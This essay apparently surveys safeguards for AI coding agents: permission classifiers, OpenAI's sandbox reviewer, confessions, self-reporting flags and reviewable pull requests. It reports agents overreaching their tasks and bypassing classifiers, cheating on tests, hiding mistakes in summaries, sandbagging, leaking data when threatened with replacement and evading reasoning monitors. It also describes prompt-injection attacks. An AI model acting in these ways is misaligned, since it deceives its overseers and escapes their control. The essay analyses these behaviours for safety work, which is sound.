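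The fallback also depends on people noticing what the model has flagged. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who reviewed every action themselves blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions. In another group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. It referred all 7 overreaching actions, but participants blocked only 53.9% of them.

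A third group set standing rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and they set 114 of 140 to "ask", which left most decisions for later. When the prompts came, they approved two-thirds of the overreach. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control.

Yan's participants did much better than Anthropic's testers, but the two studies differ in almost every respect. Yan described each action in plain language and showed at most 18 prompts. Some of the overreach was mild enough that a reasonable person might welcome it, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which most participants allowed. The day was simulated, with no real money or messages at stake. Yan's study is more relevant to auto mode's fallback than to auto mode itself, which normally blocks a doubtful action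 without asking anyone.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

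These percentages don't show how often either mode leads to harm overall, because they leave out every session that the safety systems did not flag. If the systems flag a larger share of harmless sessions in auto mode, the auto mode percentage falls even though auto mode is no safer. Users also chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval for production systems because mistakes there do more severe harm under any kind of review. Anthropic does not give the number of sessions in each group.

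### Error rates from different tests

Anthropic has published several other error rates for auto mode. Each comes from different material, so they can't be combined into one figure or read as a trend.

| Material | Result for auto mode |
|---|---|
| 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' ordinary use | Blocked 0.4% of benign actions |
| 52 overeager actions from real sessions at Anthropic | Missed 17% |
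| 1,000 generated attempts to send data out | Missed 5.7% |
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company | Missed 12% before Anthropic strengthened the classifier and 7% afterwards |

The rate for overeager actions is the most relevant to everyday use, because the agents in those sessions really had gone beyond their instructions. It is also the least precise, since with 52 cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. A request to "clean up the PR", for example, does not authorise the agent to overwrite the branch's history.

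Anthropic said in the engineering post that 17% was a substantial improvement for people who had turned off all prompts, but arguably worse for anyone who reviewed every action carefully. In its August announcement, the company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Apollo inserted attacks into records of real coding sessions, and the attacks were more malicious than anything Anthropic expects Claude to do unprompted. Anthropic used some of them to improve the classifier, and Apollo then tested it again on others that Anthropic had never seen. On this second set, auto mode caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. The improvement therefore extends beyond the examples Anthropic used. The 7% combines both sets, so the rate on entirely new attacks may be higher.

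Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But the latest Claude models resisted almost as well with no reviewer, with an average attack success rate of 0.09%. The test is therefore mainly evidence about the models, because auto mode had little room to improve on them. The effect of a reviewer is easier to see with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where attacks succeeded in 19.03% of attempts with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's own reviewer. OpenAI released a new version of that reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the comparison.

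### Tests by outsiders

Outsiders have had limited ways to check these figures. *Ajar* (2026), a comparison of defences for agents, notes that Anthropic has not released auto mode's source code, so the researchers had to test auto mode inside Claude Code.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the first independent evaluation. The researchers gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as cancelling "stale" jobs on a shared cluster. Each task involved targets the user had authorised and similar ones the agent was supposed to leave alone. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 142 were unsafe, and auto mode allowed 115 of those (81.0%).

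Much of this came from the exemption for edits inside the project. The test environment kept its lists of jobs and stored files in the project folder. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for cancelling a job, it sometimes edited the list directly, bypassing the classifier. The classifier also missed 70.3% of the unsafe actions it did check and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. To do better, it would need information about who owned each job, which is in the tool outputs Anthropic removes. The same model completed 29.7% of chores safely without permission checks and only 32.8% with auto mode.

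Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their 81% with Anthropic's 17%, because they designed their tasks to be hard to judge. They also tested only one model, ran each prompt once in a simulated environment, and used the version of auto mode available in April 2026. Most software projects don't keep live records in files that an agent can edit. Some teams do manage servers that way, and the exemption matters more for them.

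Ambiguous requests are common, and they affect how much work a reviewer has to do. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) found that Claude Code never exceeded the user's request in a set of scenarios when the prompt spelled out what it was allowed to do, but overstepped in 17.1% of them when that statement was removed. This figure measures the agent's behaviour, not a reviewer's, and its closeness to auto mode's 17% miss rate is a coincidence. The result suggests that users can prevent some overreach by stating the limits of a job at the start.

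Auto mode gives great weight to what the user says, and an attacker could exploit that. *Ajar* found that auto mode allowed every call tested when the instruction was in the user's message. This is a problem when the user pastes in an attacker's prompt, as an employee did in Anthropic's internal exercise. Anthropic has since added a category of actions that the classifier should refuse even if the user asks, including sending code or secrets to outside parties. A user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Anthropic does not report repeating the exercise with this rule in place.

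Outside research has also challenged the perfect score on prompt injection. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* describes an attack that the security researcher Johann Rehberger published in August 2026. The attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in auto mode in 60–80% of a small number of runs. Rehberger cautioned that this was not a general success rate, but it shows that at least one attack worked, which the 72 scenarios could not rule out.

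Willison described an attack that would be hard for any version of auto mode to catch. A package's instructions might tell the agent to run a helper program before the tests, and the helper might steal data. In the glob upgrade, this would look like an ordinary set-up step. NVIDIA's red team and Scott Logic, a software consultancy, both point out that a check before execution can't control what a command does once it starts. Anthropic tells its classifier to examine scripts the agent has written before letting them run, but a stranger's package contains code the agent didn't write and may never have read.

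### OpenAI's reviewer at the sandbox boundary

OpenAI's equivalent, Auto-review, checks only the actions that would leave the sandbox. According to the product's documentation, *Auto-review*, the sandbox itself doesn't change, and the agent works freely within Codex's usual file and network limits. When the agent needs to go beyond them, it asks for permission, and a second agent decides in place of the user.

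Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 needed review. The reviewer approved 713 and refused 7. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Manual approval would have interrupted someone for all 720. OpenAI estimates that, overall, sessions stop for a person about 200 times less often with the reviewer than with manual approval.

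OpenAI built it for reasons much like Anthropic's. Some of its staff had switched to full access or written rules that allowed every command beginning with "python" to run outside the sandbox.

On synthetic tests, the reviewer refused 90.3% of overeager actions. It also refused 99.3% of the actions caused by prompt injection that would have run an attacker's code, revealed secrets or uploaded data. That rate fell to 90.2% when OpenAI included destructive deletions and data tampering, though Trębacz and colleagues consider most of the additional misses minor. These figures again come from a vendor, and OpenAI built the tests partly because its own traffic contained too few dangerous cases to measure. But unlike Anthropic, it has published the reviewer's source code.

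Trębacz and colleagues say their testers sometimes misled the reviewer into approving commands, and that they don't expect a system of this kind to provide guarantees. The reviewer also never examines what happens inside the sandbox. Auto mode checks more, because it examines shell commands wherever they act. But a mistaken approval does less damage in Codex if most of the agent's work stays behind a boundary that the reviewer can lift only when it gets a specific request.

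### Harm spread across several actions

An agent can also cause harm through a series of steps that each look acceptable. Suppose a test fails on unusual file names during the glob upgrade, and the agent reads some customer records to reproduce the problem. It saves a few of them as a test file, and much later it pushes the branch to a public repository. Reading the records helps with the task, saving a test file is an ordinary edit, and the user asked for the push, but together these steps publish customer data.

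Auto mode considers some context when it judges an action, because its classifier can see earlier tool calls. It also now checks whether a push goes to a public destination. But to stop this push, it would have to connect the push to records the agent read perhaps hundreds of actions earlier, and the classifier doesn't see the tool outputs that contain those records. OpenAI's reviewer might see only the request to push.

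The problem grows as agents work for longer. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, built to work unattended for very long periods, that kept trying to get around restrictions where earlier models had stopped. OpenAI paused internal use of the model after several such incidents and concluded that safeguards must also assess where a sequence of actions is leading.

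Before restoring access, OpenAI added a monitor that watches the whole session for signs that the agent is getting around a user's instruction or a safety limit. If it finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user, who examines the work and decides whether the agent may continue. OpenAI also trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions and made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done.

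To test the new safeguards, OpenAI recreated a few situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. One of these was a command that would have ended every process the model had permission to stop on its machine if the command had not timed out. OpenAI gives no numbers for the test, and the model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replays. Because OpenAI had designed the safeguards in response to the same incidents, the test is weak evidence of how well they would catch unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. Several weeks after restoring limited access, OpenAI reported no further serious attempts to get around the safeguards.

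Such a monitor can detect a harmful sequence only once enough of it has happened, so some steps may already have taken effect when the session pauses. It also depends on a person's judgement, and frequent false alarms would bring back approval fatigue. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since adjusted it to interrupt less. OpenAI has not published how often the monitor pauses a session, or how often users then let the work continue.

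## The case for agents that report their own actions

A reviewer outside the agent sees only part of the agent's work. Auto mode's classifier doesn't receive tool outputs, and OpenAI's Auto-review doesn't examine what happens inside the sandbox. The model running the agent has processed nearly all of the work, including error messages and failed attempts, and advocates of self-reporting want to train it to disclose that information.

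Reporting, unlike a network limit or a block, leaves the agent with every tool it had. Reports can also show people where to look. A developer who receives ten library upgrades a day can't read hundreds of commands for each, but could look closely at the two where the agent reported a skipped test or a guess. This saves time only if the developer can trust the other eight reports, which list no problems.

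A report can also reveal errors that no permission rule covers. Suppose the agent misreads glob's migration notes and assumes that the new version treats hidden files as the old one did. All its edits and commands are permitted. An operator can forbid deleting tests but can't write a rule against misunderstanding a document. If the agent reports that it made this assumption without checking it, a reviewer knows to check how the new version treats hidden files.

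Agents often have the information such a report needs. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) examined 467 episodes in which agents running on five models cheated on programming tasks by writing code that satisfied the test but not the specification. In 454 of them (97%), both judges found that the agent had recognised the conflict in its reasoning. The agents' accounts to the user then varied widely by model. For deliberate cheating, at least, the main difficulty is getting agents to include this information in their reports.

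### Kinds of self-report

Agents can report at different points in a job:

| Report | When the model writes it | Possible content in the glob upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Final summary | At the end of the job, as part of its answer | The library is at version 10.3.3 and the tests pass |
| Running status note | During the job, for the user or for the agent's own later use | Three files repaired, two still failing |
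| Confession | After the answer, when the operator requests it | The tests were supposed to stay intact, but one is disabled |
| Flag | Alongside the action | A call to a reporting tool as the agent disables the test |

Users mostly read an agent's final summary. The summary has to report what the agent did and also satisfy the user, so training that rewards satisfying answers can favour summaries that play down failures.

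In a long job, an agent may work from a condensed history, so a misleading status note can affect the agent as well as the user. Tom's Hardware's *Unreleased OpenAI Astra model added terrifying rogue additional instructions to its remit* covers several incidents that OpenAI disclosed in 2026, including some in which models added instructions to their summaries to conceal mistakes. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* adds that this happened many times during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol. If a model writes its final report from such a summary, the report may also conceal the mistakes.

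Requiring an agent to fill in a form alongside its final answer may not help much. In *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, Rocchia (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol 100 synthetic logs of agent work. In each log, a tool had accepted a query but never returned the results, and the user then asked a question that only those results could answer. The model had to answer and, in the same response, fill in a record with a section for anything unresolved. In 70 cases, it wrote in the record that nothing was unresolved. In the other 30, it mentioned the missing results in both the record and the answer, so the record disclosed nothing that the answer had left out.

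But when Rocchia asked the model directly whether any call had left data missing, it answered yes for all 110 logs checked. The specific question worked much better than the general invitation to list unresolved matters. Rocchia, an independent researcher, designed the form and tested it on only one model in one scenario. The experiment did not test a record requested after the answer, as confessions are.

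### How confessions work

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model has answered, a system message asks it for a report on that answer. The report contains:

1. a list of the instructions, constraints and objectives, stated or implied, that the answer should have satisfied;
2. an analysis of whether the answer satisfied each one;
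3. a list of the uncertainties, ambiguities and difficult judgements the model encountered.

For the glob upgrade, the list might include moving to version 10.3.3, fixing all affected code and leaving the tests intact. An agent that had disabled a test would have to mark the last objective as failed and explain why.

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the model to write these reports. This method gives each output a score, called a reward, and adjusts the model towards outputs that score well. The reward for the main answer combines many qualities, such as correctness, helpfulness and style. A separate grading model scores the confession only for honesty, by checking whether the list of objectives is complete, the analysis is accurate and the uncertainties are covered. The confession's reward does not affect the answer's reward.

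A model that admits to cheating keeps whatever reward it earned by cheating and earns a further reward for the admission. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a tip line that lets people turn themselves in without losing what they gained. This leaves the incentive to cheat unchanged, but if an admission reduced the reward for the answer, training would teach the model to conceal its cheating.

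The grader doesn't need advance labels showing which answers broke a rule, so developers can add confession training to their ordinary training tasks instead of building special ones where they already know the truth. But the grader can be wrong, and a model might learn to fool it here too.

### Why honesty might pay

Barak and colleagues argue that honesty would be the easiest way to earn the confession's reward, even if the model could sometimes fool the grader. In their example, a model given a hard programming task has a 10% chance of passing the tests if it tries to solve the task properly, and a 50% chance of fooling the grader if it uses a trick. With one point for success and none for failure, the proper attempt earns 0.1 points on average and the trick 0.5, so training favours the trick.

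After using the trick, the model has to confess. Suppose that a false confession also fools its grader 50% of the time, so it is worth 0.5 points on average. A true confession earns the point whenever the grader can verify it. The model can show how the trick worked, so the chance of verification might be 90%, which makes the true confession worth 0.9. Honesty earns more than lying whenever that chance is above 50%. The difficulty of the programming task no longer matters, because the model can admit to using the trick without solving the task.

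The argument requires true admissions to earn the reward more often than false denials do. Barak and colleagues expect this to hold best for blatant and deliberate misbehaviour, which leaves the clearest evidence. It is less certain for subtle faults, such as choosing the more convenient of two readings of a request, where the agent may have little evidence to show. If the grader accepted 80% of false denials but could verify only 70% of true admissions, an agent would earn the reward more often by denying its fault.

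OpenAI tested the idea by deliberately using a weak grader for both the answers and the confessions. The task was to write text with a set number of words in each sentence, such as a chef's letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The grader was bad at counting, and the model learned to write the required number after each sentence whether or not the sentence had that many words. The chef's opening sentence, for example, is labelled "(12)" but has 11 words.

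As training went on, the grader caught fewer of the wrong counts in the answers. The confessions became more accurate, although the same weak grader was scoring them, and by the end the model admitted the failure in nearly all cases. The argument predicts this result. However, the task suited the method, because the fault was easy to check once the model had confessed it. OpenAI also didn't repeat the experiment without confession training, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from it.

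The blogger abhishuoza reproduced part of the result with Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. Its confessions became more honest over 100 training steps, while it kept labeling most sentences with the required word count regardless of their actual length. But abhishuoza had told the model to add the labels, because it didn't discover the trick by itself. A program that counted the words exactly also graded the confessions, so the experiment doesn't show what a model learns from a confession grader it can fool.

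In the same experiment, abhishuoza put the model under pressure to appear successful. Its confessions stayed honest when it was told in its instructions about a reviewer who liked confident answers, or that failures would count against it. But when it was told to claim full compliance whatever the truth, it confessed to only about 3% of its failures.

### What confessions miss

OpenAI reports an average false-negative rate of 4.4% across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. It counts a false negative when the model breaks an instruction and doesn't confess. On that definition, 4.4% is a share of all answers, including those that broke no instruction. If the model misbehaved in 30% of its answers, for example, it would have failed to report about 15% of its misbehaviour.

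Training also accounts for only part of the accuracy, because the model often gave good confessions without it. Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer version of the training. It made little difference when the model had behaved well, but when the model had misbehaved, the trained version was more likely to name an objective it had failed as a result and less likely to say it was unsure what had happened.

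Results appeared to get worse on one test in which the model was told that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. Some models respond by deliberately giving wrong answers. In most of the missed cases, the confession admitted to the wrong answers but did not clearly give the reason for them, so an operator reading it would not learn that the model had done badly on purpose.

OpenAI found that when models failed to confess, it was almost always because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't realised it had made a mistake. That is reassuring about deception, but it means confessions miss a common kind of failure. An agent that overlooks some of the files affected by an upgrade, as many did in tests by Luo and colleagues, can't confess to missing them.

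Checking more carefully before reporting can help with this. When abhishuoza required models to number every word in their reasoning before confessing, most of the incorrect confessions disappeared. Larger models were more likely to check without being told. In the glob upgrade, the operator could make the agent search the repository for the old function name and rerun the tests before it writes its report.

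Confessions can also omit problems that nobody asked about, a limit that Barak and colleagues acknowledge and attribute to the report's rigid structure. That structure may also mislead readers if an attacker has changed what the agent thinks its task is. Suppose a tampered README tells the agent to send a settings file to an outside address, and the agent thinks the instruction is legitimate. Its confession might list sending the file as an objective and mark it as achieved. A careful reader could still notice that the objective didn't belong on the list.

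A model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts, is better suited than a confession to revealing the unexpected. Barak and colleagues see the two as complementary. In their comparison, a monitor that read confessions often did worse than one that read the chain of thought, although confessions improved the results in some tests. Many of the tests didn't suit confessions well, because they measured what had influenced an answer rather than whether the model had broken a rule.

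Confessions have the advantage of not depending on readable reasoning. OpenAI found that they still worked when the model had answered without a chain of thought. This advantage matters more as monitoring a model's reasoning becomes less reliable. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's safety document as stating that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading such monitoring in some tests.

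### Training agents to raise a flag

A confession arrives only when somebody requests it. Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026), in *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, instead trained agents to call a reporting tool while they were covertly misbehaving. They prepared the training examples as follows:

1. They ran agents in 45 artificial environments, with instructions to pursue a hidden side task while doing the user's job.
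2. A labeller who had the full description of both tasks identified each tool call that served the hidden one.
3. The researchers inserted a call to the reporting tool alongside each of those calls.
4. They trained each model on the results, using about 400 pairs of contrasting examples per model.

The training relies on the strong tendency of language models to continue familiar patterns, so that a model that misbehaves covertly will usually also call the reporting tool. It doesn't try to make the model honest or change its goals. Lee and colleagues expect this narrow habit of reporting to be easier to instil than honesty in general.

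They tested the trained agents in 15 other environments, involving hidden flaws in code, system administration and simulated office work. A typical test run was about twice as long as a typical training run. Their main measure was the rate of undetected successful attacks, which is the chance that the agent completes the hidden task multiplied by the chance that a successful attempt goes undetected. For example, if an agent succeeded in 60% of runs and failed to report a tenth of those, the rate would be 6%.

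| Model | Undetected successful attacks before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 56% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 33% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41% | 9% |

The agents raised almost no false flags on harmless runs, which matters if people are to keep paying attention to the flags. On average, the flags also did better than a separate GPT-4.1 monitor set to a 5% false-alarm rate on harmless runs. They were especially useful when no single action looked suspicious. In one test, the agent kept booking needlessly expensive flights, but each booking looked normal. The monitor did as well or better when a single action, such as downloading malware, revealed the problem.

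The training had little effect on general ability. Across seven benchmarks, the models with the reporting habit stayed closer to their original performance than models trained with any other method tested. One of those methods taught GPT-4.1 to ignore hidden instructions, but it also reduced the model's compliance with harmless system instructions from 97% to 4%.

These results support the claim that reporting can leave an agent's abilities intact, including its ability to misbehave. GPT-4.1 still carried out hidden tasks when instructed to, so reporting improves safety only if the operator acts on the flags.

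All three models date from around early 2025, and current agents are much more capable. The results don't show whether the habit would persist in a model that can work unattended for days. Lee and colleagues also found that no single defence withstood a determined adversary, although combining flags with monitoring held up best.

In most of the tests, the researchers had told the agent to misbehave. In a smaller set, the agent managed a company's email and discovered that an executive wanted to replace it. Some agents then misbehaved without being told to, and fewer of those cases went undetected when the agents had been trained on more examples. One agent called the reporting tool while forwarding confidential information to a competitor. The experiments did not cover ordinary overreach, such as an agent disabling a test because it believes the user would approve. An agent might not see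 that as something to report with a tool meant for secret schemes.

### Other honesty training and Marks's assessment

Li, Phuong and Tan (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained GPT-4.1 on much simpler material. They used 385 school-level questions, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, for a total of 770 examples. After every answer, the user asked whether it was true, and the model learned to reply honestly. The researchers then gave the model agent tasks with a hidden objective and instructions to keep it secret.

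The model always denied having a hidden objective before training and almost always admitted it afterwards. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, rose from 0 to 0.98. Questioning recovered between 28% and 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task. But the test measured whether the model disclosed its instructions, not whether it gave a true account of its actions, so an admission counted as correct even if the agent had failed to carry out the hidden objective.

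The method has a drawback, because half the training examples contain wrong answers. In follow-up work from 2026, Chaurasia, Tan and Li describe an increase in factual mistakes on similar questions as an undesirable side effect.

In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) compared several methods on older Claude models. They counted a statement as a lie if the model believed it to be false, and built five situations in which the models often lied. Training on general examples of honesty raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%, and adding prompts that encouraged honesty raised it to 65%. These simple methods worked better than attempts to give the model a separate honest personality.

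Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher who worked on that study, has assessed these experiments as a group. He distinguishes between correcting lies that a model would otherwise tell and creating a separate channel that stays honest even when the model's ordinary answers are dishonest. He thinks the evidence supports correction, provided that the training includes situations in which the model would have lied. According to Marks, when Li left out the training on wrong answers, the training on honest admissions had almost no effect. The method therefore seems to depend on training on wrong answers, which also makes the model less accurate.

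Marks is less convinced by the evidence for a separate honest channel, which is what confessions are meant to provide. In Anthropic's experiments, models that had learned to lie about something repeated the lie in the part of the response reserved for honesty. He thinks OpenAI's tests don't settle the matter, because GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well before training. OpenAI's researchers found no deliberate omissions in the confessions they examined, before or after training, so there may have been little dishonesty to remove. Marks suspects that training mainly made the reports more thorough. That is useful, but it doesn't show that a model with a reason to hide something would confess.

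OpenAI's researchers agreed that they hadn't designed the tests to provoke dishonest confessions. They pointed to the experiment with the weak grader as better evidence, because in it the model learned to cheat without being told to and still became more honest about it. Marks wants to see a test in which the model lies in its confessions before training and stops afterwards. He works for a competitor and helped develop an alternative method, but the two sides agree on most of the facts. He also expects researchers to eventually get a separate honest channel to work.

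Some researchers have tried putting that channel in a separate component. *Split Personality Training* (2026) places the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that is switched off while the model produces its main answer, so training the reporter can't change how the model does its ordinary work. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) trained adapters to report behaviours that researchers had planted in a model, such as switching into French. The adapters' average hit rate was 0.66, compared with 0.39 for an earlier method. Those behaviours are general habits, which are easier to describe than the events of a long job.

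### Reports from newer models

The experiments with confessions and the reporting tool used models from 2025. Most evidence on newer models comes from asking them about their behaviour without special training, and it is less encouraging.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model examined tried to cheat at least some of the time in tests of hacking ability. When AISI asked the models afterwards about prohibited or suspicious actions, they did not consistently acknowledge them, and they described them as wrong less than half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos Preview both sometimes described such actions as acceptable.

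AISI points out that some of those answers may reflect a misunderstanding of the rules. If an agent describes its action accurately but considers it permitted, a person still has enough information to disagree. A report that leaves the action out is much less useful. AISI also found that models often didn't discuss the cheating in their chain of thought, so a monitor reading the reasoning could miss it as well.

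Asking models how honest they are is no substitute for testing them. *AgentHabit* (2026) asked 14 models how they typically handle their mistakes, and they chose open admission in 96.4% of responses, but they openly admitted mistakes 22.9% of the time in their actual work.

Error rates in ordinary reports differ greatly between models. In *The Agent Knew* (2026), between 5% and 71% of reports that followed a knowing violation were false, depending on which of four open-weight models wrote them. Giving the agents a true log of their actions before they reported reduced one kind of false report only from 80% to 71%. Better checking may therefore correct honest mistakes but do little about knowing misstatements. In *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), models that broke more rules also tended to disclose fewer of their violations, so the agents that most need supervision may give the least useful reports.

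OpenAI appears to treat honest reporting as a condition for releasing a model. After it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short in staying within its authorisation and in how it told users about its work, according to Blaze Media's *OpenAI cancels its latest chatbot* (2026). Yet GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, which OpenAI did release, were both more likely than GPT-6 Astra to "omit known obstacles when reporting their work", according to OpenAI's safety document for the two models, which thezvi quotes.

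### When the harm has already happened

One objection is that a report comes after the harm. An honest account of deleting a database doesn't restore the data. OpenAI accepts this, writing that confessions "do not prevent bad behavior; they surface it".

In many jobs, though, the agent can report what it did before the work takes effect. If it discloses the disabled test when it opens the pull request for the glob upgrade, the reviewer can have the test re-enabled before the merge.

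An early report can also limit harm that has begun. If the agent reports that it exposed an access token, the company can cancel the token within minutes. Without the report, the token might stay usable until somebody noticed the theft.

A flag can arrive sooner than a confession, because the agent raises it alongside the action. A harness could hold the action until a person had looked at it, which would turn the report into a form of approval prompt. Lee and colleagues measured how often flags exposed misbehaviour, but not how much harm such a pause would prevent. The low rate of false flags they found suggests that pauses would seldom interrupt harmless work, at least in jobs like the ones they tested.

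Developers can also use reports to prevent later failures. OpenAI sees confessions as a diagnostic tool during both training and deployment. If a model repeatedly confesses to tricking the same grader, developers can repair the grader. They would have to do this without reducing the reward for the answers it confessed to cheating on, because that would give the model a reason to hide its cheating again.

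OpenAI also trains models to behave better in the first place. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports improvements across dozens of tests after training on realistic scenarios. Such training can leave an agent with fewer failures to report, but it doesn't show whether the agent will report the rest.

Reports do little good when an action takes effect at once and nobody can reverse it. If the agent sends customer records to a stranger, even an immediate, complete report won't help anyone retrieve them. An operator who can't tolerate that outcome needs to block the action beforehand. For other actions, the value of a report depends on how often it is accurate and how much of the damage people can still undo.

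## The case for work that ends in something a person can review

A person who reads an agent's email before it is sent can stop it from going to the wrong recipient, whereas a report written afterwards comes too late. Advocates of review therefore want the agent to work freely in a disposable copy, where its mistakes do little harm, and produce a finished artefact. Nothing outside the copy changes until a person accepts the artefact.

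Programmers worked this way long before agents existed. A developer changes a separate line of the code, called a branch, and colleagues read the changes before merging them. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes a stricter version for agents that run unattended on GitHub, a code-hosting service, for example to correct documentation overnight:

1. The agent runs in an isolated container. It can read the repository but holds no credentials, and a firewall limits its internet access.
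2. If the agent wants to post a comment or open a pull request, it can only add the request to a buffer.
3. After the agent exits, separate software checks the buffer. It drops any kind of action the operator hasn't allowed, enforces a limit on their number (three pull requests per run, for example), and removes secrets and unwanted links.
4. The requests that pass these checks take effect.

This separates the work from its effect but doesn't guarantee that a person looks at the work. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, an operator can configure the last step to publish text or even merge pull requests automatically. GitHub restricts its Copilot cloud agent more firmly, letting it push to only one branch and preventing it from approving or merging its own pull request. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* adds that the person who requested the work can't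 approve it either. A developer who gave this agent the glob upgrade would need a colleague to approve the result.

### What makes an artefact reviewable

Acceptance is a useful safeguard only if the artefact has these properties:

- **Complete.** It shows everything that will happen if the reviewer accepts it.
- **Separate from its effect.** Nothing happens until then.
- **Small enough to read.** The reviewer can understand it in the time available.
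- **Attributable.** It identifies who asked for the work and who will answer for it afterwards.
- **Reversible.** If the reviewer makes a mistake, someone can still undo the result.

Few artefacts have all five:

| Artefact | Complete | Separate from its effect | Small enough to read | Attributable | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull request | Shows every changed line, but not work the agent missed | Usually, unless automated jobs run on the branch | Depends on the size of the change | Yes, if it names a responsible person | The code is, but its effects after release may not be |
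| Deployment plan (a list of changes to live servers) | Mostly, though the servers may change before anyone applies it | Yes | Often long, with the dangerous line among routine ones | Yes, if it names a responsible person | Settings are, deleted data may not be |
| Draft email | Yes, if it shows recipients and attachments | Yes | Usually | Yes, through the sender's name | No |
| Database change | Only if it shows the affected rows as well as the command | Yes, if the agent tries it on a copy | The command is, the affected rows may not be | Depends on whose account runs it | Only with a backup or a tested way back |
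| Payment | Shows payee and amount, but not whether the debt is real | Yes | Yes | Yes, through the approver | Rarely without the payee's cooperation |

A reviewer can read a one-line database deletion command in seconds without knowing whether it removes ten rows or ten million. If the agent first runs the command on a copy of the database, it can attach the number of deleted rows and a sample of them. The live data may change before someone runs the command there, so a careful operator would make the command stop if the row count differs.

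In the travel-booking example from Zhang and colleagues, the request to pay the attacker is short and clear, and it could look legitimate. To catch it, the reviewer would have to check what the company had bought, using information that didn't come through the agent.

Even a pull request can have effects before anyone merges it. Repositories often run automated jobs on proposed code, and GitHub warns that these jobs can have access to secrets. By default, when Copilot pushes changes, the jobs don't run until a person approves them, but an operator can turn that protection off. Opening a pull request in a public repository also publishes its contents immediately, and an OpenAI model has opened one against its instructions.

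The reviewer also has to approve a fixed version of the work. If the agent can push to the branch after a colleague approves it, the merged code may differ from the code the colleague read.

Reviewers ask for more than readable code. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries about pull requests written largely by AI. Respondents did not reject such work on principle, but their willingness to review it depended on whether it had a limited scope, a rationale that fitted the project, evidence beyond the automated tests, a contributor who answered questions, and an identifiable owner after the merge. These findings are based on what respondents said they would do rather than on observed reviews.

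In their survey, Rahman and colleagues distinguish reviewability from correctness. The glob upgrade might be correct, but if it arrives without explanation, the reviewer has to work out why 14 files changed. An incomplete upgrade can be easier to review if the contributor lists the repaired files and says that the database tests didn't run. They call missing explanation, testing and ownership "reviewability debt" because the reviewer has to supply whatever the contributor left out.

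### When to require an artefact

Review takes a person's time and delays the work, so it is worth requiring only when checking an action beforehand is much better than checking it afterwards. That depends mainly on whether the action is hard to undo. If the agent reformats a file on a private branch, the developer can inspect the change next week and restore the old version in seconds, but if it deletes the only copy of a database, inspecting the deletion later won't recover the data.

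An agent's mistakes can be hard to undo once they affect other people. The operator can delete a mistaken email from its own records, but the recipient may already have read and acted on it. Recipients also never agreed to bear the risk of the agent's mistakes.

Changes to shared systems get harder to undo over time. Suppose an agent alters a library that five teams use. Each team may build on the new behaviour before anyone notices a fault, and restoring the old version would then break their work. The user who gave the agent the job may not know who those teams are.

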